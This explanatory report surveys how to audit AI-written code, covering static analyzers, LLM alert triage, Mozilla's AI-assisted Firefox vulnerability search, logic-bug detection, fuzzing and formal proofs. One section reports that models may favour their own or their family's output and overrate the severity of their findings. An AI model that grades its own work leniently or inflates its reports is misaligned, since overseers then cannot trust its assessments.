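Line 2 makes sure that the customer has logged in. Line 4 takes the order number from the web address, and line 5 pastes it into a database command. The customer should supply a number such as 1047, but an attacker could supply a piece of database code, and the database would run it. This is SQL injection, and data-flow analysis finds it in three steps:

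1. The tool's rules list `request.args` as a source, so the tool marks `order_id` as untrusted on line 4.
2. Line 5 joins `order_id` to other text, so the tool marks `query` as untrusted too.
3. On line 6, `query` reaches `db.execute`, which the rules list as a sink. The tool raises an alert that shows the path through lines 4, 5 and 6.

The usual fix, which also clears the alert, is to send the order number to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the number as code.

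The second fault remains. Any logged-in customer can read someone else's order by changing the number in the web address, because the function never checks whose order it is. A standard data-flow rule doesn't report this. A product page might use almost the same ten lines correctly, because everyone should be able to see every product. The function is faulty only because customers should see only their own orders, and that requirement appears nowhere in the code.

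A static analysis tool can check an access control rule if someone states it. For example, it can follow every path from a web request to the orders table and report any path that doesn't compare the order's owner with the logged-in customer. But someone has to state the rule for each application because, as *ABSENTIA* (2026) points out, access control is defined differently in each one, whereas injection needs only one definition per programming language.

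Without such rules, the tools do very badly. The static analyzers that *ABSENTIA* tested found none of 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws. In *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), static analyzers raised almost no alerts at the location of the flaw, and Semgrep's rules for web routes raised alerts on both vulnerable and repaired versions. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the missing-authorization entry in a standard catalog of software weaknesses, rates the effectiveness of static analysis as "limited". Tools can recognize common authorization libraries, but they have difficulty with custom schemes and may raise false alarms on pages open to anyone.

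This is a large gap for AI-written code in particular, since access-control faults made up 29% of the vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues confirmed.

### Detection rates on real vulnerabilities

More studies have shown that a static analysis tool can find faults than have measured how many it misses. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 static analyzers and found that 182 papers showed a tool could detect vulnerabilities, but only 39 measured its detection rate. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) had already noted that missed faults were the less studied problem.

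The measured rates depend heavily on the test code. Xiong and Zhang ran several tools on the OWASP Benchmark, which has 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them with a deliberately planted fault. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) used 20,000 samples of real C and C++ code, half with a known vulnerability and half with one that developers had fixed. The table shows the share of samples with at least one alert.

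| Tool | Artificial Java programs: vulnerable | Artificial Java programs: safe | Real C and C++ code: vulnerable | Real C and C++ code: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 97% | 68% | 21% | 21% |
| Semgrep | 90% | 75% | 47% | 48% |

The difference in languages may explain part of the gap, but the results on real code are still poor. Both tools flagged the fixed samples about as often as the vulnerable ones, so an alert did not indicate whether the known vulnerability was present.

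Even the 21% detection rate is probably too high, because Tang and colleagues counted any security alert in the files that the fix had changed, even if it concerned something else. When they examined some of the cases where a tool's score had dropped most sharply between years, only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts touched a line that the fix had changed. But an alert on a fixed sample may point to a different real fault, so the last column overstates the false alarms.

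In *An In-Depth Analysis of the CodeQL Ecosystem*, Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026) tested CodeQL on more than 7,000 known vulnerabilities in seven languages. They counted an alert as a detection only if it concerned a similar type of fault, was near the lines that developers later fixed, and disappeared after the fix. By this measure, CodeQL detected about 2% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ and less than 30% in every other language. Still, it could have caught more than 50 of the vulnerabilities before they became public.

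Deeper analysis doesn't guarantee better results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, ran six tools on 320 real vulnerabilities in Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. Each tool missed more than 90% of them, partly because no tool covered more than 18 of the 84 vulnerability types. MirChecker, which uses abstract interpretation, found only one vulnerability. In 25 of the most popular projects from the same collection, 82% of its alerts were false. The tool with the lowest share of false alerts, 15%, raised only 20 alerts.

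Static analysis tools find real faults when run on enough code. In *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* (2023), a study of embedded software, CodeQL found 709 defects, including 302 security vulnerabilities, and only 34% of its alerts were false. The study doesn't show how many defects CodeQL missed.

An audit has a small advantage over scanning each change as it arrives, because the tools can scan the whole codebase. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) collects 15 Python vulnerabilities that built up over several commits, each of which looked harmless. Semgrep and Bandit, a scanner for Python, caught two when they scanned commit by commit and four when they scanned the complete code. One of the four barely counts, because Bandit flagged a hardcoded key but missed more than 200 entry points to the program that had no permission check.

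A scan can also fail without anyone noticing. Tang and colleagues found that 79% of their Semgrep cases had warnings about timeouts or code that the tool couldn't parse, even though every run reported success. An auditor should check these warnings before taking a lack of alerts as a good sign.

### Results on AI-written code

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human judgment on 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o. The reviewers checked each sample for one particular type of vulnerability and found it in 39% of them. CodeQL detected 34% of the vulnerable samples, and 67% of its alerts were correct. Semgrep detected 54%, but only 52% of its alerts were correct.

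Semgrep classified 60% of the samples as secure, compared with the reviewers' 61%, but it agreed with them on only 65% of individual samples. The totals were close because Semgrep's missed faults and false alarms roughly canceled out. The vulnerability rates that Veracode and Cotroneo et al. measured with scanners could therefore be too high or too low.

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports even worse detection. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only 7.6% of 250 AI-written samples, and CodeQL flagged none of 90 samples in which Blain and Noiseux's own tool had proved a fault. Many of these faults involved arithmetic. For example, a program may multiply two numbers to calculate how much memory it needs, get a result too large for the computer to store correctly, and reserve too little memory.

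Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the competing tool, and they chose programming tasks where security mistakes are likely. Their proofs show that some number would cause the fault, but not that an attacker could get that number into a real program. The study is better evidence that the usual scanners miss arithmetic faults than of how many faults they would miss in a typical codebase.

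### Packages and passwords

Some scanners check a program's list of required packages and versions against public databases of known vulnerabilities. The security organization OWASP recommends running one, such as npm audit or cargo audit, on every list of packages that an AI model produces. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* explains that models often suggest versions that were current in their training data but now have known vulnerabilities.

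A match doesn't prove that the program is vulnerable, because the program may never use the faulty part of the package. A scan can also miss a harmful package that is new. If an attacker registered one last week under a name that an AI model had invented, the databases may not list it yet. OWASP therefore also recommends checking a package's age, download count and maintainer's history.

Other scanners look for passwords and access keys left in the code. Some keys have a recognizable format, such as a fixed series of letters at the start, but ordinary passwords don't, so the scanner has to rely on clues such as a variable called "password". It should also search the commit history, because deleting a password from the current version leaves it in the older ones. If a scanner finds a password that still works, the company has to replace it as well as delete it.

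### Sorting the alerts

Someone has to review the alerts after a scan. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee ran CodeQL on 110 Java projects for *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026). The ten noisiest rules alone produced 19,456 alerts that didn't match the known vulnerabilities, and about 60% of those alerts concerned log injection. An auditor of AI-written code can't simply turn that rule off, because log injection is also one of the faults that models most often left in their code in Veracode's tests.

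Sajadi and colleagues examined 500 of CodeQL's false alarms by hand. In 37%, the program already had a suitable protection or could never follow the execution path in the alert. In 29%, the code was harmless where it ran, for example in a test. In another 28%, CodeQL had treated data as untrusted although it came from someone the application trusted, such as an administrator. So the lack of a stated rule about who may do what causes false alarms as well as missed faults.

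The researchers also rewrote the CodeQL rules to avoid these mistakes. The new rules removed 82% of the examined false alarms, but only 16% of all results from the ten rules, because many of the corrections depended on details of a particular project. The new rules also missed one of the eight correct results.

Language models can take over some of this sorting. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 433 alerts at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Of these, 76% were false, and people needed 10 to 20 minutes to check each one. When simply asked whether an alert was real, the four models recognized only 26% to 52% of the false alarms. The best method used static analysis to work out which conditions would all have to hold for the bug to occur, then had a model judge whether they could all hold. It removed 94% to 98%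 of the false alarms, for at most 12 cents and about a minute per alert.

But this method also dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs. With Claude Opus 4, about 112 alerts would have remained for people to check, which would take roughly 19 to 37 hours instead of 72 to 144, but Tencent would have missed about 13 of the 105 real bugs. Normally, a second person at Tencent checks every alert that the first one dismisses, to guard against such misses.

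Xiong and Zhang found an even sharper trade-off in a sample of 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects. An agent based on GPT-5 recognized 93% of the false alarms but dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities, while one based on a DeepSeek model dismissed none but recognized only 39% of the false alarms. The best result came from 50 alerts in C and C++ projects, where an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 recognized 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 real problems.

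These samples are small, and the models are much weaker than current ones. *SastBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that sort alerts, found that stronger models tend to do better, so the losses may have shrunk. But sorting can only remove alerts. In the shop example, even a perfect sorter would not find the missing permission check, because the scanner never raised an alert about it.

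## How well does AI-assisted review work on an existing codebase?

An AI model can also search for faults instead of sorting a scanner's alerts. It can read the code, infer what the code is meant to do, and look for places where the code does something else. In principle, it could detect that the online shop never checks whose order it is showing. One of the most detailed accounts of such a search is from Mozilla, which used AI models in 2026 to look for vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

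### How Mozilla searched Firefox

Mozilla experimented with having older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read risky code and report possible vulnerabilities. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the results showed some promise, but there were too many false alarms to do this on a large scale. An engineer may need a long time to disprove a convincing report that a model produced quickly.

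In February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla a set of bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. After fixing them, Mozilla built its own harness, which is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, tasks and a way to test its suspicions. The harness became part of a longer process:

1. Mozilla chooses a file or function to search, based on engineers' judgment and automated signals.
2. It tells an agent, in essence, that this part of the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case.
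3. The agent proposes a fault, writes an input that should trigger it, and runs Firefox on that input.
4. If the fault doesn't appear, the agent revises its idea or drops it.
5. Mozilla compares the reproducible findings with bugs it already knows about and removes duplicates.
6. Engineers rank the remaining bugs by severity, then write, review and test the repairs.
7. Mozilla releases the repairs in a new version of Firefox.

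Many agents worked at once, each on its own temporary machine and its own file. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, settled on a similar arrangement. SecurityBrief reports that the company concluded a single agent session could not meaningfully cover a large codebase, because the work consists of testing many narrow suspicions in parallel.

### Why running a test case cut the false alarms

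Many of the bugs that Mozilla found were memory errors. For example, a program may release a piece of memory when it closes a picture, then use that memory again because another part of the program still refers to the picture. A model that only reads the code may flag this as a possible error in many places. In most of them, a check elsewhere, perhaps in a different file, makes the error impossible, but the model can easily miss that check.

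An agent can check a suspected bug more reliably with a test case. It can write a small web page that should cause the error and open it in a copy of Firefox that runs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports when a program uses memory incorrectly. If the tool reports an error, the bug is real, even if the model's explanation of it is partly wrong. Otherwise, the agent can look for what prevented the error and try again, without an engineer having to read about the failed attempt. This is especially useful when the agent has been told that a bug exists, because without a way to test its ideas, it might report something for every file.

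Anthropic calls a check of this kind a "task verifier" and used one in its search of Firefox. It also recommends such checks for repairs, with one test to confirm that the original bug no longer appears and others to confirm that the rest of the program still works. Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted its reports largely because each came with a small test case, a detailed demonstration and a proposed repair.

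Discarding suspected bugs that the agent can't reproduce may throw out real ones. For instance, a fault that depends on rare timing may not appear in the agent's tests but may still affect users. Mozilla gives no estimate of how many real bugs it lost this way.

The tests also need rules about what counts as a fair demonstration. Some of Mozilla's searches targeted the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. In these searches, the agent was allowed to alter the part of Firefox inside the sandbox, because a real attacker might already control that part. It was not allowed to alter anything outside, because then the test would have shown only that a modified browser was unsafe.

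Engineers also saw many failed attempts in the harness's logs to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used in earlier years. The attempts failed because Mozilla had since changed the design to block it. An auditor could use logs like these as evidence that a particular defense works, although they cover only the attacks that the agents tried.

### The numbers, and the dispute over 271

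Anthropic's search with Opus 4.6 took two weeks and covered nearly 6,000 files. It led to 112 reports, including 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. The other 90 reports were not necessarily false alarms, because Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to send everything it found, including crashes that might not affect security.

Mozilla then ran its own process with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had shared with selected organizations. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs the model found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Normal behavior, such as visiting a web page, could trigger a high-severity bug. A moderate bug requires unusual and complex steps from the victim, and a low one does little harm. At least two of the bugs Mozilla has described had been in Firefox for 15 years or more.

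Mozilla normally assigns a high rating based on the type of memory error, without trying to build an attack. The rating does not mean that an attacker could take over the browser with that bug alone, because getting past Firefox's other defenses usually requires combining several bugs. This approach makes sense for a company that intends to fix everything anyway, but an auditor who has to tell a client how much danger it is in would need to know more.

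In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mozilla's process with Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mozilla's process with Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's process with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
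| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla split a total of 111 roughly into thirds, so the three figures are approximate. More than 100 people wrote code for the fixes, and others sorted reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases.

Some readers compared the figure of 271 with Mozilla's public security notices and got a different count. The notices for Firefox 150 group the bugs that Mozilla found itself into three entries, so a reader could count either three entries or the 316 bugs listed under them (154, 55 and 107). The same notices credit Anthropic by name with only three vulnerabilities, which came from its earlier work.

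Mozilla replied that it found 45 of the 316 bugs in other ways, such as fuzzing, manual inspection or the same process with other models, which leaves the 271 it credited to Mythos Preview. But outsiders can't confirm that number from the notices, which don't identify the bugs that Mythos Preview found. Mozilla published 12 of the detailed bug reports early, though it normally keeps them private for several months. It says it chose them somewhat arbitrarily, so they show what the model could find but not what a typical finding looked like.

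The counts of 22 and 271 also don't show that Mythos Preview was 12 times as good as Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the first search from outside, while Mozilla ran the second with a harness its engineers had been improving and its own staff to handle the results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found the same problem in broader data. At 21 large organizations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on such searches had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same faults. Epoch AI judged that the new model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and recognizing which faults were serious.

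### How much the search missed

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities Firefox contained, so Mozilla's results don't give a detection rate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as writing that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all." He reported that Mozilla had seen no type of vulnerability that people could find but the model could not, and none that an elite human researcher could not have found. But Mozilla could make this comparison only for vulnerabilities already found, and its later account acknowledges that Firefox still has undiscovered bugs.

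A single model, Opus 4.6, did less well in a test by ZeroPath, a company that sells its own security scanner. ZeroPath gave it 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities and tried four combinations of instructions and tools. The best combination found about a quarter of the vulnerabilities, with many false alarms, and the results varied between runs. ZeroPath has a commercial reason to show that a model needs a larger system around it, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. Still, the inconsistency matters to auditors because a second run may find something in a file where the first found nothing.

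### Would it work as well on other software?

Firefox differs from a codebase that agents wrote last year. People wrote most of Firefox over more than two decades, and researchers had already fuzzed and inspected it heavily. The easy bugs were presumably gone, so a similar search of newer, less tested code might find more bugs for the same effort.

However, Mozilla had advantages that many companies lack. It already had systems for building Firefox and running it on huge numbers of test inputs, and its engineers understood the code well enough to judge each report. If no person has read the code, an auditor may have to judge the reports without help from such engineers.

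Firefox may also be unusually familiar to the models. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and widely used open-source projects, and worst on specialized systems such as medical devices or a bank's internal software. It is unclear where agent-written code falls. A model may find the style familiar, but it won't have seen years of public discussion about the program, as it may have for Firefox. Deng and colleagues' study shows that agents can find real faults in such code, but it doesn't show how many they missed.

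Results from other open-source projects are mixed. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl several times, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new model did much better than they had. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) describes a later batch of 45 reports that Anthropic sent to curl. By November 9, the maintainers had assessed 25 of them and concluded that six described minor vulnerabilities and 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. The lead maintainer has also credited Anthropic with finding a significant vulnerability that curl fixed in October.

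That record seems to conflict with the 94.2% "true positive rate" that Anthropic publishes for findings that outside security firms have assessed, partly because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's rate can include real bugs that someone had already reported or that weren't worth fixing, whereas curl's maintainers judged whether each report described a vulnerability in their program. A project's own maintainers may also know why suspicious code is safe. An auditor who quotes a false-alarm rate should therefore say who judged the alarms and by what standard.

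The rate also leaves out most of what the models produced. As of November 2, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 candidates. Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has sorted them. In October, people had reviewed roughly 6,000 of the about 29,000 candidates recorded by then. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic had not told maintainers about some vulnerabilities it had confirmed, because Anthropic and its partners lacked the staff to handle them.

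### Bugs that don't crash the program

A memory error often crashes a program or triggers a tool such as AddressSanitizer. The missing permission check in the online shop does neither. It is a logic bug, in which software breaks a rule, or invariant, about how it should work, and often nobody has written that rule down.

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using a model to find them:

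- In agentic code review, an agent reads the code, forms suspicions and tests them.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue step by step that the code obeys its rules, and looks for a bug where the argument fails.
- In AI-assisted fuzzing, the model helps to set up a program that tries large numbers of generated inputs.
- In symbolic execution, an engine runs the code with symbols in place of actual values, as in algebra, and calculates which inputs would lead to a particular result.

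The test used 21 logic bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database program SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the code as it was before each bug was fixed. In each run, it could submit up to 1,000 inputs, and the run succeeded if any input produced different results in the old and fixed versions. Each method had three runs per bug and was counted as finding the bug if at least one succeeded.

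The researchers did this twice. In the blind trials, the model had to infer the rule from the code, and in the informed trials, the researchers told it the rule. The table gives the results reported in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Method | Bugs found blind (of 21) | Bugs found when told the rule (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
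| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

The two simplest methods did best, probably because they rely on reading code and working out its purpose, which current models do well. Fuzzing can try inputs very quickly, but it needs an automatic sign of failure, and logic bugs seldom produce one. Giving the fuzzer the rule to check barely helped, perhaps because random inputs rarely produce the particular situation in which the program breaks it. In the symbolic execution trial, the model had already found 13 bugs by reading, and the engine then failed to confirm 11 of them.

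For an auditor, the difference between the two columns may matter more than the ranking. Code review found almost twice as many bugs when the model was given the rule. A company that kept its specifications, as StrongDM does, could give an auditor's model something like the informed version of the task, but if only the code remains, the model has to look for bugs without being given the rules.

Anthropic had earlier built an agent that tried to infer such rules from the code. It read function names, comments and other documentation, worked out what each function should do, and wrote tests to check that. This approach is reasonable when a person wrote the comments, but less so when one agent wrote both the comments and the code.

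Newer models did much better on the blind version of code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of these bugs had been public for years, so the models might have seen them in training. In a separate round, the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, and Caliptra, a security component for chips. These finds are better evidence that the models can do more than remember known bugs.

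These detection rates are probably higher than an auditor could expect. The model was told to look for a bug and wasn't penalized for submitting hundreds of useless inputs. The researchers could also immediately confirm a success by comparing the old version with the repaired one. An auditor has no repaired version, so someone would have to decide whether each odd result was a bug or intended behavior. The test measures how many logic bugs a model can expose, but not how many false alarms it would raise.

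### Is a model a fair judge of its own family's code?

According to Stanford Law School's article, a model that misses a fault when writing code may miss it again when reviewing that code. Claude might also be more lenient when it audits code that Claude wrote.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. But choosing the better of two pieces of research is quite different from searching code for a fault, so the bias could be larger or smaller in an audit.

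Models can also overrate the severity of what they find. Of 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed more than 90% as real but only about 62% as high or critical, according to CyberScoop. So more than a quarter were real faults that the model had rated too severely. Some of the reviewers worked for Anthropic. Most of the code was not written by the model, so this isn't evidence about whether it favors code from its own model family.

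A test case offers some protection against favoritism. If an agent makes a program crash, it doesn't matter what the agent thinks of the code. But the agent's judgment still affects which suspicions it pursues and how soon it gives up. Its judgment matters even more with logic bugs, because the agent may have to decide whether a strange result is what the author wanted.

The rebuilt Linux tools are a rare case of code audited by the same family of models that wrote it. New Claude agents found many memory errors but missed the options in `less` that did nothing. Shafique and colleagues didn't have another company's model audit the same code, so the agents may have missed the options because Claude models share a blind spot or because the options were hard to notice.

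Using a second model from another developer might help, since models seem to miss different things. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test by the company Vidoc in which Claude Opus 4.6 found a known vulnerability in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. In another test, the small open model Qwen3 32B did well on one operating-system bug but labeled code with a different bug as safe. These examples partly answer a question that Monperrus left open, but they involve only a few faults, all in human-written software.

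Each additional model can also add false alarms if the auditor accepts every warning. The same article describes a short piece of code that seems to pass a user's text straight into a database command, but the program discards that text a few lines later. Of 13 Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 clearly identified the code as harmless, and two others were borderline.

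## What do testing and mathematical proof add?

Tests and proofs give auditors firmer evidence than a model's code review. A model may find a fault in one run and miss it in the next, and when it reports nothing, an auditor has little to check. A passing test shows that the program handled one input correctly, whereas a proof covers every input but only for a property that somebody has written down.

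### How a fuzzer chooses its inputs

Suppose customers of the online shop can add a photo to a product review, and a program shrinks the photo for display. A fuzzer starts with a few ordinary photos, called seeds, and damages copies of them. It may flip a bit, delete a block of data or join half of one file to half of another. It runs the program on each copy, often testing thousands of copies a second, and saves any that cause a crash, a hang or an error report from a tool such as AddressSanitizer.

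Most damaged photos are useless because the program rejects them at its first check. Modern fuzzers therefore measure coverage, meaning which parts of the program run on each input. If a damaged photo reaches a part that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed and damages it further.

Coverage feedback can save a fuzzer a lot of work. Suppose the program accepts a photo only if it begins with four particular bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so four random bytes have about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, coverage shows when the fuzzer has the first one right. The fuzzer can then keep that byte and move on to the next, so it needs at most 256 tries per byte, or 1,024 in all.

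Some parts of a program may run only when a customer pays in a foreign currency, or with a setting the test machine doesn't use. If no input reaches that code, a fault in it can't cause a crash, however long the fuzzer runs. An auditor should therefore ask which code the fuzzer never reached, as well as how many inputs it tried. Ordinary fuzzers aren't designed to find backdoors, though researchers have adapted fuzzing to do so.

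Running a line of code may not be enough to expose a fault in it. Runtime Verification, a company that specializes in formal verification, checked a Rust rewrite of C code from an operating-system kernel using differential fuzzing, which gives two programs the same input and compares the results. One mismatch led the engineers to an arithmetic fault in the C code, of a kind that the usual scanners often missed in AI-written samples. The faulty line calculates how much memory a picture needs by multiplying the bits per pixel by the width and the height, but the result can't exceed about 2.1 billion. At 32 bits per pixel, a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is fine, but one of 10,000 by 10,000 gives 3.2 billion. A fuzzer that tried only small pictures could run this line many times without exposing the fault.

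After the engineers corrected a mistake in the rewrite, the two programs matched on all 54,019 inputs, which covered 93% of the possible jumps between pieces of code. For the test, the engineers had compiled the C code without an option that the kernel normally uses, which changed the code's behavior. Auditors should test the program as the company builds it.

Differential fuzzing may be especially useful in an audit because it can reveal some faults that don't cause a crash. In the shop's invented history, an auditor could send the same requests to the versions before and after commit 4. The new version would accept a two-day-old text-message link that the old one would reject. Somebody would still have to decide which differences the company wanted.

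### How many passing tests are enough?

An auditor might also want to estimate a program's reliability. The standard statistical calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the auditor draws them at random from real use.

If the program fails on a share p of real uses, one random test passes with probability 1 − p, and n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the auditor needs enough tests to make this at most 1%:

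(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

To show with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an auditor needs about 46,000 tests without a failure. For less than once in a million, she needs about 4.6 million. The 99% means that a program with a failure rate at or above the limit would have at most a 1% chance of passing all the tests. If a test fails and the developers repair the program, she has to start counting again, because the repair may have broken something else.

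Some companies could run that many scenarios. StrongDM's team can run thousands an hour, so 46,000 would take it two days at most. But the calculation wouldn't apply if the team ran the same few hundred scenarios repeatedly, or if the scenarios differed from what customers do. It also assumes that somebody can tell a pass from a failure, and any failure that StrongDM's language model missed would count as a pass.

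Even a perfect run of 46,000 tests gives no assurance about an input that only an attacker would send, because the calculation measures how often customers run into a fault by chance. On the shop's order page, customers normally click links to their own orders. An auditor who replayed 46,000 of their requests would probably see only correct pages, and could fairly conclude that the page rarely fails in ordinary use. An attacker who deliberately requested another customer's order could still exploit the missing permission check every time.

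A fuzzer tries strange inputs, so it provides better evidence about attacks. But its inputs don't come from real use, and each one depends on which code the earlier ones reached. So an auditor can't use this formula to turn a hundred million crash-free runs into a failure probability.

### The three parts of a proof

Formal verification needs a program, a stated property and a proof that a computer can check. A simplified and corrected version of the shop's order page can serve as the program:

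```
1  def show_order(customer, order_id):
2      order = find_order(order_id)
3      if order is None or order.owner != customer:
4          return "No such order"
5      return order
```

The property is that, for every customer and every order number, if the function returns an order, that order belongs to the customer.

The proof covers each way the function can end. On line 4, the function returns a message instead of an order, so it can't break the rule. It reaches line 5 only if the condition on line 3 is false, which means the order exists and belongs to the customer. The property therefore holds for every order number, including any that an attacker might choose.

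The same argument fails for the earlier version of the page because it lacks the ownership check. If somebody had stated the rule, trying to prove that the page followed it would have exposed the fault.

For real programs, people or AI systems write the proof in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. In *Prediction*, a blog post about AI and formal verification, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for language models. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

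The checker can't determine whether the property is the right one. A function that returned "No such order" to everybody would also satisfy the property above, so the shop also needs a rule that customers can see their own orders. If support staff need to see customers' orders too, the property is too strict. The proof also depends on `find_order` returning the order with the requested number, and on `customer` being the person who has logged in.

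### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, formally verifying most software cost more than living with its bugs. The usual example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. According to Kleppmann, it had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. He also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

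Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. To fuzz a library, a programmer writes a short entry point that passes the fuzzer's data to the library and may also contain assertions, which are conditions that should always hold. The project drew properties to prove from these existing entry points.

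EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each entry point, Claude proved the compiled program would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Rocq checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks. Fuzzing cannot establish this because there are more than 10²⁴ possible files of just 10 bytes.

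The proofs come to about 180 million lines, a figure also reported by Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions at about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read all that, but an auditor can rerun the checker instead and spend her time on the properties and assumptions. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the properties that Claude could not prove, so outsiders can check part of the work.

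Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes. In libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, it found a buffer overflow, where the program writes past the end of a piece of memory. A proof attempt can expose such a bug because the argument fails where the program misbehaves. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof covers the repaired version, so an auditor would need to check which version the company uses.

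Claude's few weeks and seL4's 20 person-years aren't directly comparable, because the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Most of Claude's proofs show that a program doesn't crash or break the test's assertions, which a program that did nothing could often satisfy. In one case, Claude came closer to the seL4 result by proving that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard.

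The no-crash property is very useful to auditors of AI-written code because it makes sense even if nobody knows what the program is for. But the project also depended on existing fuzz tests. A company whose agents wrote the code last year may have none, or only ones that the same agents wrote. Code that the entry points never reach would also remain unproved.

The proofs also assume a simplified computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. They leave out hardware faults and libraries that a program loads while it is running. Many web servers handle several requests at once on the more common x86 processors, so the proofs wouldn't directly apply to them.

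*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a step toward proofs for more common machines. Two security companies produced what they believe is the first published proof to cover everything a Linux program does on an x86 processor. Like Anthropic and Theorem, they worked with the compiled program instead of its source code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result.

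### Fuzzing a program that Lean had verified

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows what a proof can be worth in practice. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

The blog's author told a Claude agent to look for faults in the code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn the code had been verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive for a kind of program that has had many such errors.

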